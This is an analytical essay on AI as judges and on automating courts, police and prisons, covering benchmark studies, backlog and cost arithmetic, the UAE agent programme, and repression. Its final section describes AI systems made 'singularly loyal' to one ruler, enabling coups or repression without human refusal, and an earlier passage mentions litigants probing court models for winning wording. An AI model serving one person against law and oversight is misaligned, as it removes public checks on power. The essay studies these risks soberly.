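*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), from the University of Chicago, is the best-known comparison of AI and human judges. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges. The model received the facts, the legal arguments, the statute and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to uphold or reverse the lower court's decision. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

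The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o and law students who had taken the same test responded to precedent but not to sympathy. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this didn't work. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rule and ignores everything else.

Their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a more ordinary question, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had earlier put to 61 federal judges. The question was which state's law applies when two Nebraska residents crash their cars in Kansas and one sues the other in a third state. A Wyoming court has to use the law of the place where the accident happened, so Kansas law applies. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. On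 these facts, the researchers took that to be Nebraska, where both drivers live. The experiment had eight versions, which varied the court, the place of the accident and which driver seemed more sympathetic.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech article, gives the scores for several models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
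| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Somebody who always picked the place of the accident would score 50%, because they would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic driver, so the sympathy the judges showed in the war crimes case did not recur.

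The judges' 52% may understate how well they can apply the law. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but a loose standard invites judges to use discretion, and some may have departed from the law on purpose. Federal judges can also hand this kind of technical question to a clerk. The experiment still shows that a model can apply a stated rule to stated facts more reliably than a good judge working alone. Stronger models have replaced GPT-5 since its release in August 2025.

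Models did worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, the body that rules on disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% on factual correctness and below 40% on legal reasoning, and the examiners said that one of the judgments would be "disqualified outright". Scores like these go out of date quickly. In the Chicago experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 50% and GPT-5, released four months later, scored 100%. The finding about grading may last longer. When the researchers had another model mark the Polish exam, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. A court that used one model to hear appeals from another would need to check that the appeals model could judge the other's decisions competently.

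Much of the law depends on looser words than "place of the accident", above all "reasonable". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how 26 models and ordinary people answered 25 questions about reasonableness. The models' answers generally tracked the people's, but they varied less, sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and were more favourable to governments and corporations. The government is a party to every criminal case, so even a small bias in its favour would matter in all of them.

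Models have other biases, some smaller than people's. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found a weaker halo effect in models than in people, meaning that prestige swayed the models less. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The models' results also varied between runs, so a model may not always treat like cases alike.

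### What the experiments leave out

In the Chicago experiments, the facts were settled before the judge or the model saw them. In a real lawsuit over the crash, the drivers would disagree about who had run the red light. Or suppose a builder claims €900 for extra work, saying the customer agreed to it by phone, and the customer denies the conversation. Knowledge of contract law can't settle whether they had that conversation, so the judge has to ask questions, look for a text message that fits one story better than the other, and decide whom to believe.

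People are not very good at detecting lies either. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people told truth from lies 54% of the time, again close to a coin toss. So a model might not have to do well to match a judge at reading witnesses. But a witness can be wrong without lying, and much of a judge's skill is knowing which question to ask next. Unlike the Chicago experiments, a fair test would have models and judges run the same hearings, with people who know what really happened.

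Judges also change the law. In 1929 a Scottish court rejected claims from people who said they had found mice in their ginger beer, because they had no contract with the manufacturer. Three years later, the House of Lords heard almost the same argument from Mrs Donoghue, who said she had found a snail in hers. It decided by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the person who drinks the product, and much of modern negligence law grew out of that case. A judge who followed precedent perfectly would probably have rejected her claim.

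Posner thinks the models' formalism comes partly from the text they are trained on. Judges' published opinions give what he calls the official story, in which the law dictates the result, and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. In his lecture he noted that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A formalist would clearly be the wrong judge for the ginger beer case, but in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, a formalist model that never gets the rule wrong might be better than waiting a year for a decision.

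### The argument over small claims

Most people who favour AI judges would start with small cases, where going to court can cost more than the claim is worth. Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, thinks people are unlikely ever to accept a machine's decision on intensely personal matters, such as a child's welfare. He expects confidence to come sooner in commercial and compensation disputes. He has proposed that the parties should know which decisions a machine makes and should always be able to appeal to a human judge.

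That is level four, and some people would accept it. The legal commentator David Lat writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that when he was contesting a traffic ticket, he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" if the court had offered one. He proposes trying AI in minor cases where all parties consent. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) makes the commercial case that automated arbitration would be predictable, efficient and very cheap. The Chicago results support the claim of predictability, at least for clear rules. Different federal judges could apply different law to identical car crashes, while GPT-5 would apply the same law each time.

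Vos's second condition, a right of appeal, is weaker than it sounds because most people never appeal, as with the Dutch traffic fines, and most decisions therefore go unexamined. It protects people who know they have a case and have the time to pursue it. A small claims court could compensate by having a human decide a random sample of cases from scratch, including those nobody appealed, and publishing how often the machine's decision differed.

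Another objection is that the state owes people reasons. Posner points out that a model can give plausible legal reasons that didn't drive its decision, but he says the same is true of judges. If a written judgment is valuable because the loser can find flaws in it and appeal, a model's judgment can serve that purpose too. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that legal interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, and that supporters of AI interpretation haven't plausibly explained what else it takes. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute the related hope that models can make judging more objective by finding empirical evidence of what a legal text means.

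Once we accept that judges also rationalise, only the concern about responsibility seems to remain from this objection. Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." When a judge decides a case, the public can criticise that judge and a higher court can correct them by name. This matters a lot when the sentence is ten years in prison, but less in a dispute over a €300 deposit that would otherwise get no hearing, where the parties could be allowed to choose whether an AI decides.

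Repeated errors worry me more than missing reasons would suggest, so it helps to put numbers on them.

Suppose 100 judges each decide 1,000 small claims a year and get 5% of them wrong, for different reasons. That makes 5,000 wrong decisions, spread over all sorts of people. A model that got 2% of the same claims wrong would make only 2,000 mistakes. But if those mistakes had one cause, such as misreading contracts agreed by text message, the same kind of claimant would lose every time, and an appeal tribunal using the same model would reject their appeals too.

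The reply is that errors with a shared cause are easier to find and repair. An AI system can be tested on 10,000 cases, which is impossible with a human judge, and a court that finds the text-message fault can correct it everywhere at once. Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, told CalMatters that his product may be biased but "we can test it", which he called its advantage over humans. He is right, but the advantage depends on somebody running the tests and letting others see them. Learned Hand had not published its results when CalMatters wrote about the pilot. A bias towards governments or companies would be especially hard to spot from individual cases, because each ruling could look reasonable.

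If a court relied on a widely used model, a large litigant with thousands of similar claims could also test its arguments on that model, or a close copy, until it found the wording that won most often. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far advocacy sways models that act as judges. A court could reduce the problem by switching between models, but it would lose some of the consistency that made automation attractive.

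### When the judge only signs

Keeping a judge in charge of the final ruling answers some of these objections, but a draft can still influence the judge. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative answer "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when it comes from a clerk. A judge outside the pilot said anonymously that the draft becomes the reference point even for someone who rejects it. The court replies that research attorneys and clerks have always drafted for judges. That reply is fair for a single courtroom but weaker across a county, because clerks differ from one another, while one piece of software would give every judge the same starting point.

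*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a way around this. The judge decides first, and a model trained on the same precedents then checks whether the decision is a plausible extension of them. This keeps the judge's first view independent, and the model still catches slips. But it saves much less time than a draft does, and courts with long backlogs want to save time.

A judge could also stop reading the drafts. A federal court in Nevada dealt with an allegation of this kind on 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*. T. Matthew Phillips, representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his divorce case, and claimed that she had relied wholly on AI. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require in capital letters. Phillips said that the heading was there in ordinary type,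 and that only a machine would have missed it. This evidence is thin, because a hurried human could also have missed the heading.

American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a judge who delegates the whole decision performs no judicial act. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes her reasoning: "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function". The test has four factors, none of which depends on who or what did the reasoning: whether the act is a normal job for a judge, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in the judge's official capacity.

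The ruling covers only personal immunity and does not make a judgment written by AI valid. One district court's decision also does not bind other courts. Another district judge had told a newspaper about using AI in an election case. In February 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states responded by warning, in a senator's words, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reprints the passage.

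The remedy for someone in Phillips's position is to appeal the ruling itself. But to argue on appeal that a machine made the decision, a litigant first has to find out that it did. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document, so a judge who changes a few sentences of an AI draft does not have to mention it.

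## Why would a government automate these functions?

A government can want to automate its courts, prisons and police because it has more cases than it can hear, jobs it can't fill and a wage bill that rises every year. Some rulers would also like enforcers who never refuse an order, but the other reasons apply even to governments that don't want this.

### Queues and empty posts

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). The magistrates' courts, which handle lesser offences, had another 380,230, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019, according to the ministry's *Courts data* (2026). At least 555 trials are provisionally scheduled for 2030, according to HeadTopics' *England Wales Court Backlog Hits Record High With Trials Delayed Past 2030*, which repeats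 figures obtained by the Press Association. The Crown Court backlog is no longer growing quickly, and in early 2026 it shrank for the first time since 2023, as barristers opposed to limits on jury trials pointed out in the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026).

India's queue is about 700 times as long. Its law minister told parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). The Ministry of Law and Justice's (2025) figures from a year earlier add up to 53.1 million, so the queue grew by more than three million in twelve months. The exact total is uncertain because counts published in November range from about 50 million to 58 million. Thyagarajan reports in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* that 81,275 lower-court cases are more than 30 years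 old.

One reason is a shortage of staff. In December 2025, 4,855 of the 25,886 judges' posts in India's lower courts, nearly one in five, were vacant, according to The Pioneer's *India faces 4,855 vacancies in lower courts* (2025). In Indian government counts from 2022 and 2023, about a fifth of police posts and about three in ten prison posts were empty. Rich countries have trouble hiring too, and Singapore gave a staff shortage as its reason for adopting "prisons without guards".

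### Why guards get dearer

Even a fully staffed prison costs more to run each decade. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, in work with William Bowen on the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to play a piece as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Factories can therefore raise wages without raising prices. Concert halls also have to raise wages to keep their musicians from leaving for better-paid work, but they get no extra music for the money. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

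Prisons, like string quartets, get more expensive over time because their workers' wages rise but their productivity doesn't. If productivity and wages in the rest of the economy both grow by 2% a year, the price of a factory-made chair stays the same, because each worker earns more but also makes more chairs. A prison officer still watches one landing, so an hour of watching costs 2% more each year and twice as much after 35 years. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research group, found that staff accounted for about two thirds of American state prison costs in 2015. At that share, the total cost of running a prison would rise by about 1.3% a year.

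Baumol stressed that a country can afford the rising cost of services such as prisons, since the growth that raises wages also makes it richer. But a finance minister still sees a budget that rises every year for a service that hasn't improved. AI could make the budget rise faster if it makes office work much more productive but leaves cell searches as they are. It could also slow the rise if it puts many people out of office work, because prisons may then find it easier to hire.

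### What automation can save

Suppose a government automates a share s of the work, measured by cost, and the automated version costs a fraction c of what that work cost before. The government then saves a fraction s(1−c) of the original total cost.

Suppose a police force's officers spend 30% of their paid time on reports and case files. If software does this work for a tenth of the cost, the force saves 27% of its wage bill (0.3 × 0.9). Even if the software were free, it would save at most 30%. To save more, the force would have to automate another task, such as patrolling.

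The saving also depends on how carefully people check the machine's output. If an officer has to read every draft, and reading one takes half as long as writing one, c is at least 0.5 and the saving falls to 15% or less. Checking then becomes the biggest remaining cost of the automated work, and the obvious one to cut when money is short.

Baumol's disease then erodes the savings. The 70% of the work that people still do costs 2% more each year, so after about sixteen years the police force is spending as much as it did before the software arrived. By then the paperwork is already automated, and any further savings have to come from automating work closer to the use of force.

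### When software clears a queue

A court's queue grows whenever more cases arrive than it can finish. For example, a court with 10,000 open cases that receives 10,500 new ones a year and can finish 10,000 would see its queue grow by 500 a year. Suppose each case takes ten hours of a judge's time, four for reading and drafting and six for the hearing. If software halves the drafting and reading time, the share of work affected (s) is 0.4, the cut in that work (c) is 0.5, and the saving is 20%. Each case would then take eight hours, and the same judges could finish 12,500 a year.

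| | New cases a year | Cases the court can finish | Queue after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Drafting software | 10,500 | 12,500 | None |
| Drafting software, and 20% more cases | 12,600 | 12,500 | 10,500 |
| Drafting software, but no free courtrooms | 10,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |

The third row matters because lawyers and litigants have AI too. The Independent Media Institute credits DoNotPay, a chatbot that automates appeals, with helping to overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in Britain and the United States. In the imaginary court, a 19% rise in new cases would cancel the software's gains. With a 10% rise, the court could still clear its queue, but it would take more than ten years instead of five. Some of the extra cases would come from people with good claims who couldn't afford a lawyer before, so the software hasn't necessarily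 failed if the queue doesn't shrink.

The Crown Court looks more like the fourth row. It finished 114,188 cases in 2024 and 114,406 in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *JiN Summary Tables* (2026). Over the same period, its open cases rose from 74,016 to 80,098. Finishing roughly 5% more cases would have stopped the growth. But a trial needs the judge, jury, lawyers, witnesses and defendant on the same day, and a quarter of Crown Court trials in 2025 were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date.

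Some hearings are delayed because the defendant has not arrived. LBC's *'Scandal in plain sight'* reports that barristers surveyed by the Bar Council recorded 213 delays caused by prisoner transport over four months, 51 of them longer than five hours. Alex Chalk, a former justice secretary, said that courts routinely lose 20% to 25% of the day, and that modest improvements in transport could make them 10% to 20% more efficient. The two transport companies say that more than 99% of their journeys succeed. If Chalk is even half right, bringing prisoners to court on time would help the Crown Court more than any drafting tool. Software would help more in disputes that a court decides on paper.

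Speeding up one step can also move the queue to the next one. Britain has been deciding asylum claims faster, and the number of people waiting for a first decision fell from 90,812 in June 2025 to 40,168 a year later. In *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*, Jones (2026) reports that the backlog of asylum appeals rose by 51% over the same year, to 90,341 cases, and links the rise to the faster first decisions. The average appeal now takes 72 weeks.

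A court that let machines decide cases subject to human appeal, level four on the delegation scale, would run into the same problem. Its first decisions would cost almost nothing, but appeals would queue for human judges. There would then be pressure to automate the appeals, the last step that involves a person.

### The Emirates' two-year target

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The plan describes these agents as capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making". The stated aims are lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. During the two years, the government will judge ministers, heads of agencies and their organisations partly on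 how quickly they adopt the new standards, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

The first four agents followed in May. They handle purchasing, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents, and a strategy that also includes training 80,000 employees and at least halving the time government operations take. The government's new assistant, Mira, should open to the public in March 2027, starting with services such as work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

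Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said in October that officials chose the 50% target after reviewing all government services. They found that about 70% could tolerate some AI, while a mistake in the other 30% would be too risky. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that in the same talk he called it a "red line" for an agent's decision to affect someone's livelihood. Every agent must also connect to a central system that logs what it does. If those shares are right, reaching 50% means automating about five in every seven of the services that officials consider suitable, which leaves ministers little room to skip the difficult ones.

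The red line should keep agents away from arrests, convictions and prison sentences, all of which can lead to someone losing their job. It may be hard to maintain even when agents do only office work. Most people in the Emirates are foreigners, and many of them depend on a work permit for both their income and their right to stay. An agent that helps them by renewing permits would cross the red line if it could also refuse renewals.

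Police and courts are taking part, so far mostly through plans and agreements. In October, Dubai Police, an emirate force rather than a federal one, discussed plans to expand its use of AI agents, citing the 50% target (WAM, *Dubai Police advances Agentic AI plans*, 2026). A month later it signed a memorandum with a company, TacticaAI, to explore using AI agents in police operations (Al Ittihad, 2026). The 36 "robots" it already runs are office software that repeats routine computer tasks (Borbon, *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots as AI expands across operations*, 2026). At a police conference in November, the undersecretary of the federal interior ministry said that success depended partly on "preserving the human role in decision-making" (WAM, *Ministry of Interior organises conference on Agentic AI, zero bureaucracy in government*, 2026).

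The courts have gone further. Gulf News reports that the justice ministry has tested its case-file agents on 10,000 old cases and plans to bring them into the federal courts once trials end. The agents support five of the seven stages of a judge's review, and the judge does the other two alone. Abu Dhabi's separate assistant for prosecutors and criminal courts is already running. All of these systems are at level two or below.

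It's harder to tell how much of the plan as a whole will involve real autonomy. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company in the Emirates, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if the figure includes services where AI only assists. The official wording has since moved closer to this broader definition. In April the government promised autonomous decisions, but its November strategy aims for models "supported by" AI agents, according to the English text of WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

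Judging ministers on speed also encourages them to count generously. Dubai's electricity and water utility, which is outside the federal plan, said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of those 16 rely on a single change to how it matches up payments, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). A minister with a deadline could reach 50% in much the same way, without automating any prison functions. But the deadline also gives ministers a reason to remove human checks that slow services down, and that practice could spread to the police and the courts.

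### Cutting first, automating later

The US General Services Administration (GSA) turned to automation after losing staff. It manages federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies, and has no power to punish anyone. The Independent Media Institute reports that it lost nearly 40% of its staff after October 2024. In April 2026, it announced a plan to automate a million hours of work a year. Michael Lynch, its deputy head, said the aim was not to replace people and that the plan would address "some of the workforce challenges we've had", according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026).

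A million hours is about 500 full-time jobs. The GSA had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts and lost nearly 5,000, so the plan would make up for about a tenth of the loss. AI also accounts for less of the savings so far than it seems. In April, Lynch said that the agency had identified 400,000 hours it could save. By June, he was saying that automation had already "unlocked" 400,000 hours, and that another 500,000, more than half of the total, had come from employees who pointed out tasks the agency could drop or simplify, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

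A police force or prison service that lost two fifths of its staff could not make up the difference by dropping tasks, because someone still has to answer emergency calls and unlock cells. Its managers would be comparing an AI system with having no one to do the work, instead of with an officer, and could choose the system even if it made many mistakes.

### Who needs the machines, and who can run them

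Governments with low state capacity, meaning little practical ability to carry out their decisions, face the strongest pressure to automate. A country with millions of unheard cases and a fifth of its judicial posts vacant has more to gain from an AI judge than Singapore does, but it is less able to run one. An AI judge needs digital case files, reliable identity records, and officials who can tell when it is going wrong. It also needs people to enforce its decisions, since a ten-minute judgment does little for a landlord who then waits three years for a bailiff to act on it.

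This is probably why the most ambitious plans come from small, rich, well-organised states. Manish Ranjan, an analyst quoted by Computer Weekly, says that few governments can match the Emirates' computing capacity, and that even there the hardest part will be redesigning processes. India's law minister has said that AI will help reduce the backlog, but the measures he described in most detail in November were evening sittings and the use of retired judges, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre plans evening courts in three states to clear case backlog*. He also said that the witnesses in some of the oldest cases are dead, a problem software can't solve.

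Language models make automation somewhat easier, because they can read messy documents that clerks had to type into older software. A weak state could also buy a complete system from a foreign company, but it would then depend on a supplier it couldn't easily leave and have few people of its own who could check the results. The danger is that the government would stop hiring judges even if the system worked only passably.

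### The reformers' case

The case for automating this work is serious, and it starts with the harm that delay does now. Claire Waxman, the victims' commissioner for England and Wales, says that some victims wait nine years between reporting a crime and going to court. Many withdraw, and a prosecution can collapse without them. Delay also harms defendants. At the end of 2022, about three quarters of the people in Indian prisons were awaiting trial, and some of them will turn out to be innocent. For them, a decision next month is plainly better than one in four years if the chance of error is the same.

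The argument depends on "the same chance of error". British asylum decisions have become faster, but it will take another year or so to see whether the speed-up made them worse. The share of successful appeals hardly changed, at 39% in spring 2026 against 40% a year earlier. But appeals take 72 weeks on average, so most of those decided in 2026 probably concerned claims that officials had refused before the recent speed-up.

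Reformers also point out that the officials whom machines would replace are often biased, corrupt or violent. A driver caught by a speed camera faces no officer who might take a bribe or go easy on a friend. Albania's government used this reasoning when it gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and the job of tackling corruption. An Albanian technology specialist quoted by the Independent Media Institute objected that outsiders didn't know what data it relied on or who maintained it. Someone who bribed the right technician could gain far more than someone who bribed a traffic officer. But software can keep a record of every change, and an honest auditor can check that record more easily than roadside conversations.

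Reducing police violence may be the reformers' strongest argument for automation. Police officers who shoot often say that they feared for their lives. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait behind a door for an hour where an officer would feel forced to fire. But machines can also set off violence by people. In Colorado in 2020, police held an innocent mother and her children at gunpoint after a number-plate reader wrongly flagged a car as stolen. Reformers can argue that a patient robot would have frightened the family less, while critics can argue that an officer who checked the plate before drawing a gun would not have frightened them at all.

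Governments can reduce court delays in other ways, but some of these are politically harder than adopting software. Britain's government had planned to let judges try some Crown Court cases without juries to shorten the queue. It dropped the plan in October 2026 after strong opposition, and the justice secretary said the legislation would have held up the rest of his reforms, according to Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*. The Los Angeles court, by contrast, introduced its drafting tool by signing a contract.

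## Who gains power when machines replace officers?

Some researchers think that the need for police officers, soldiers and prison guards restrains rulers even where courts and elections don't, and that automation could remove the restraint. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to rule by force needs many people to apply it.
2. Those people sometimes refuse, delay, leak or defect, and rulers who expect this hold back from orders that their own forces would find outrageous.
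3. Machines that obey whoever controls them could do the same work without those people.
4. A smaller group could therefore rule against the wishes of a larger number of people.

The argument holds even if some officers remain, because a ruler can find 2,000 willing people more easily than 50,000.

### Seoul, December 2024

At 10:29 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament and tried to track the whereabouts of judges and politicians, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson recounts that an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, and he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked, "Aren't you ashamed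 of yourself?", and he backed down. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it ended about six hours after it began.

Tokson argues that automated forces would have followed the order, because shame wouldn't have stopped them, and that there would have been nobody to blow the whistle afterwards.

The soldiers' reluctance was one of several reasons martial law failed. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits the citizens who rushed to the National Assembly, the lawmakers who climbed its walls, and the votes that crossed party lines. But these would not have helped much if the troops had been willing to shoot.

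Some officials did obey Yoon, however. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, had carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful, and removed him from office, Newsday reports. A month after Yoon declared martial law, the presidential security service used officers and vehicles to block investigators who came to his residence with a court warrant to detain him. An appeals court later sentenced Yoon to seven years in prison and said he had used the service "like a private army", according to KIOS's *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years in prison* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), and Yoon is appealing against a separate life sentence for rebellion.

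Soldiers used their discretion to hold back from an unlawful order, but bodyguards also used theirs to hold off a lawful warrant. Yoon's plan depended on many people, and those at the parliament's doors were less willing to carry it out than the chief of police. If the force at the doors had been automated, the chief's obedience might have been enough for the plan to succeed.

Software could already help with part of such a plan. Face recognition can search a city's cameras for judges and politicians, and running that search requires much less of an officer than dragging a lawmaker out of the chamber.

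### Guards who can turn on their ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the problem is smaller than it looks when the state has a powerful enemy. Such a threat makes officers more loyal, because if they seized the government they would have to defeat the enemy themselves.

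This is less reassuring for a ruler whose main enemy is his own population. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that security forces can bring down a ruler without seizing power themselves, by standing aside while a protest movement overthrows him. Such a ruler has the most to gain from police who can't change sides.

A ruler who replaced officers with machines would also save money. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) note that rulers must pay the people who repress on their behalf and risk their disloyalty. Their paper is about digital technology in general, which helps both governments and their opponents. For example, phones let protesters organise but also let the police locate them. Dragu and Lupu use game theory to work out which effect is stronger when a government tries to stop an opposition group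 before it can mobilise.

A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how it works. The government prevents the opposition from organising with probability *r*, which costs it *ar*²/2. If prevention fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability *p*. Reaching that probability costs the opposition *bp*²/2. Holding power is worth 1 to each side. The government does best by choosing *r* = *p*/*a*, and the opposition by choosing *p* = (1 − *r*)/*b*. Together these give *r* = 1/(1 + *ab*) and *p* = *a*/(1 + *ab*). Better technology lowers *a*, *b* or both.

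| | *a* | *b* | Chance that prevention works | Opposition's chance if it organises | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Cheaper for the opposition only | 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Cheaper for the government only | 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Cheaper for both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Repression rises in every case, even when the technology helps only the opposition. A stronger opposition gives the government more reason to stop it early, and an opposition that expects to be stopped has less reason to try. Dragu and Lupu also prove, in a more general model, that technology leads to more preventive repression and makes it more likely to succeed. Whether the government is safer overall depends on how much the technology helps each side, and they conclude that an authoritarian government would never allow a technology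 that only helps people organise. Machines that replace police officers do the opposite, making repression easier while doing almost nothing for protesters.

The model also implies that successful repression can make a country look peaceful. If nobody dares to organise, the police shoot no protesters and the country's record on violence improves.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its population comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of face recognition. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

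Unrest led officials to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues isolated the unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder or rain affects whether people gather but not police budgets. The effect was then larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

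To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at how much unrest followed weather that favoured it. Less unrest followed where the police already owned more face recognition. Each additional standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by a quarter, or by half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. Neither did face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, so the result is unlikely to reflect only richer or better-run local governments.

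The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the finding about purchases. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions of the test. The data also rely on news reports from a country that censors the news, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

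They also found that police departments that bought the technology hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and that more of their new recruits worked at desks and fewer on patrol. This supports the third step of the argument in the case of surveillance, since software did some of the work of people on the street. The study doesn't show whether software can replace the people who make arrests, and it didn't measure whether fewer patrol officers meant fewer refusals. Desk officers can still leak documents, but they don't have to face protesters in person.

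### A ruler, a supplier, nobody or the machines

The power that officers lose would most obviously go to whoever gives the machines their orders. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they carry out one person's orders above everybody else's. He could later replace even the people who had helped him take power.

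They don't expect this to happen by default, because many people will press for government systems that follow the law. But a head of state often commands the armed forces lawfully, so he can openly demand that the machines obey him. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, instructs it to prioritise his directives, and allows only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but he replaces the staff anyway.

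Scenarios that end in a sudden coup mostly involve armies. Police, courts and prisons matter more for backsliding, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on his power while working within the system. Forethought notes that governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully against his opponents.

Tokson describes how this could work in the United States. Cameras that watch a whole district could catch almost every resident speeding or jaywalking at some point. Under current law, that would let the police arrest nearly anyone they chose and search the person and their car. Local officials could also gain power, not just presidents. American sheriffs have a long history of corruption, and a sheriff with an automated force would have fewer deputies who could report his misconduct.

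An elected government could also become safer from coups, and most citizens would welcome that. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites used force or the threat of it. Machines that obeyed only lawful orders could not have taken part.

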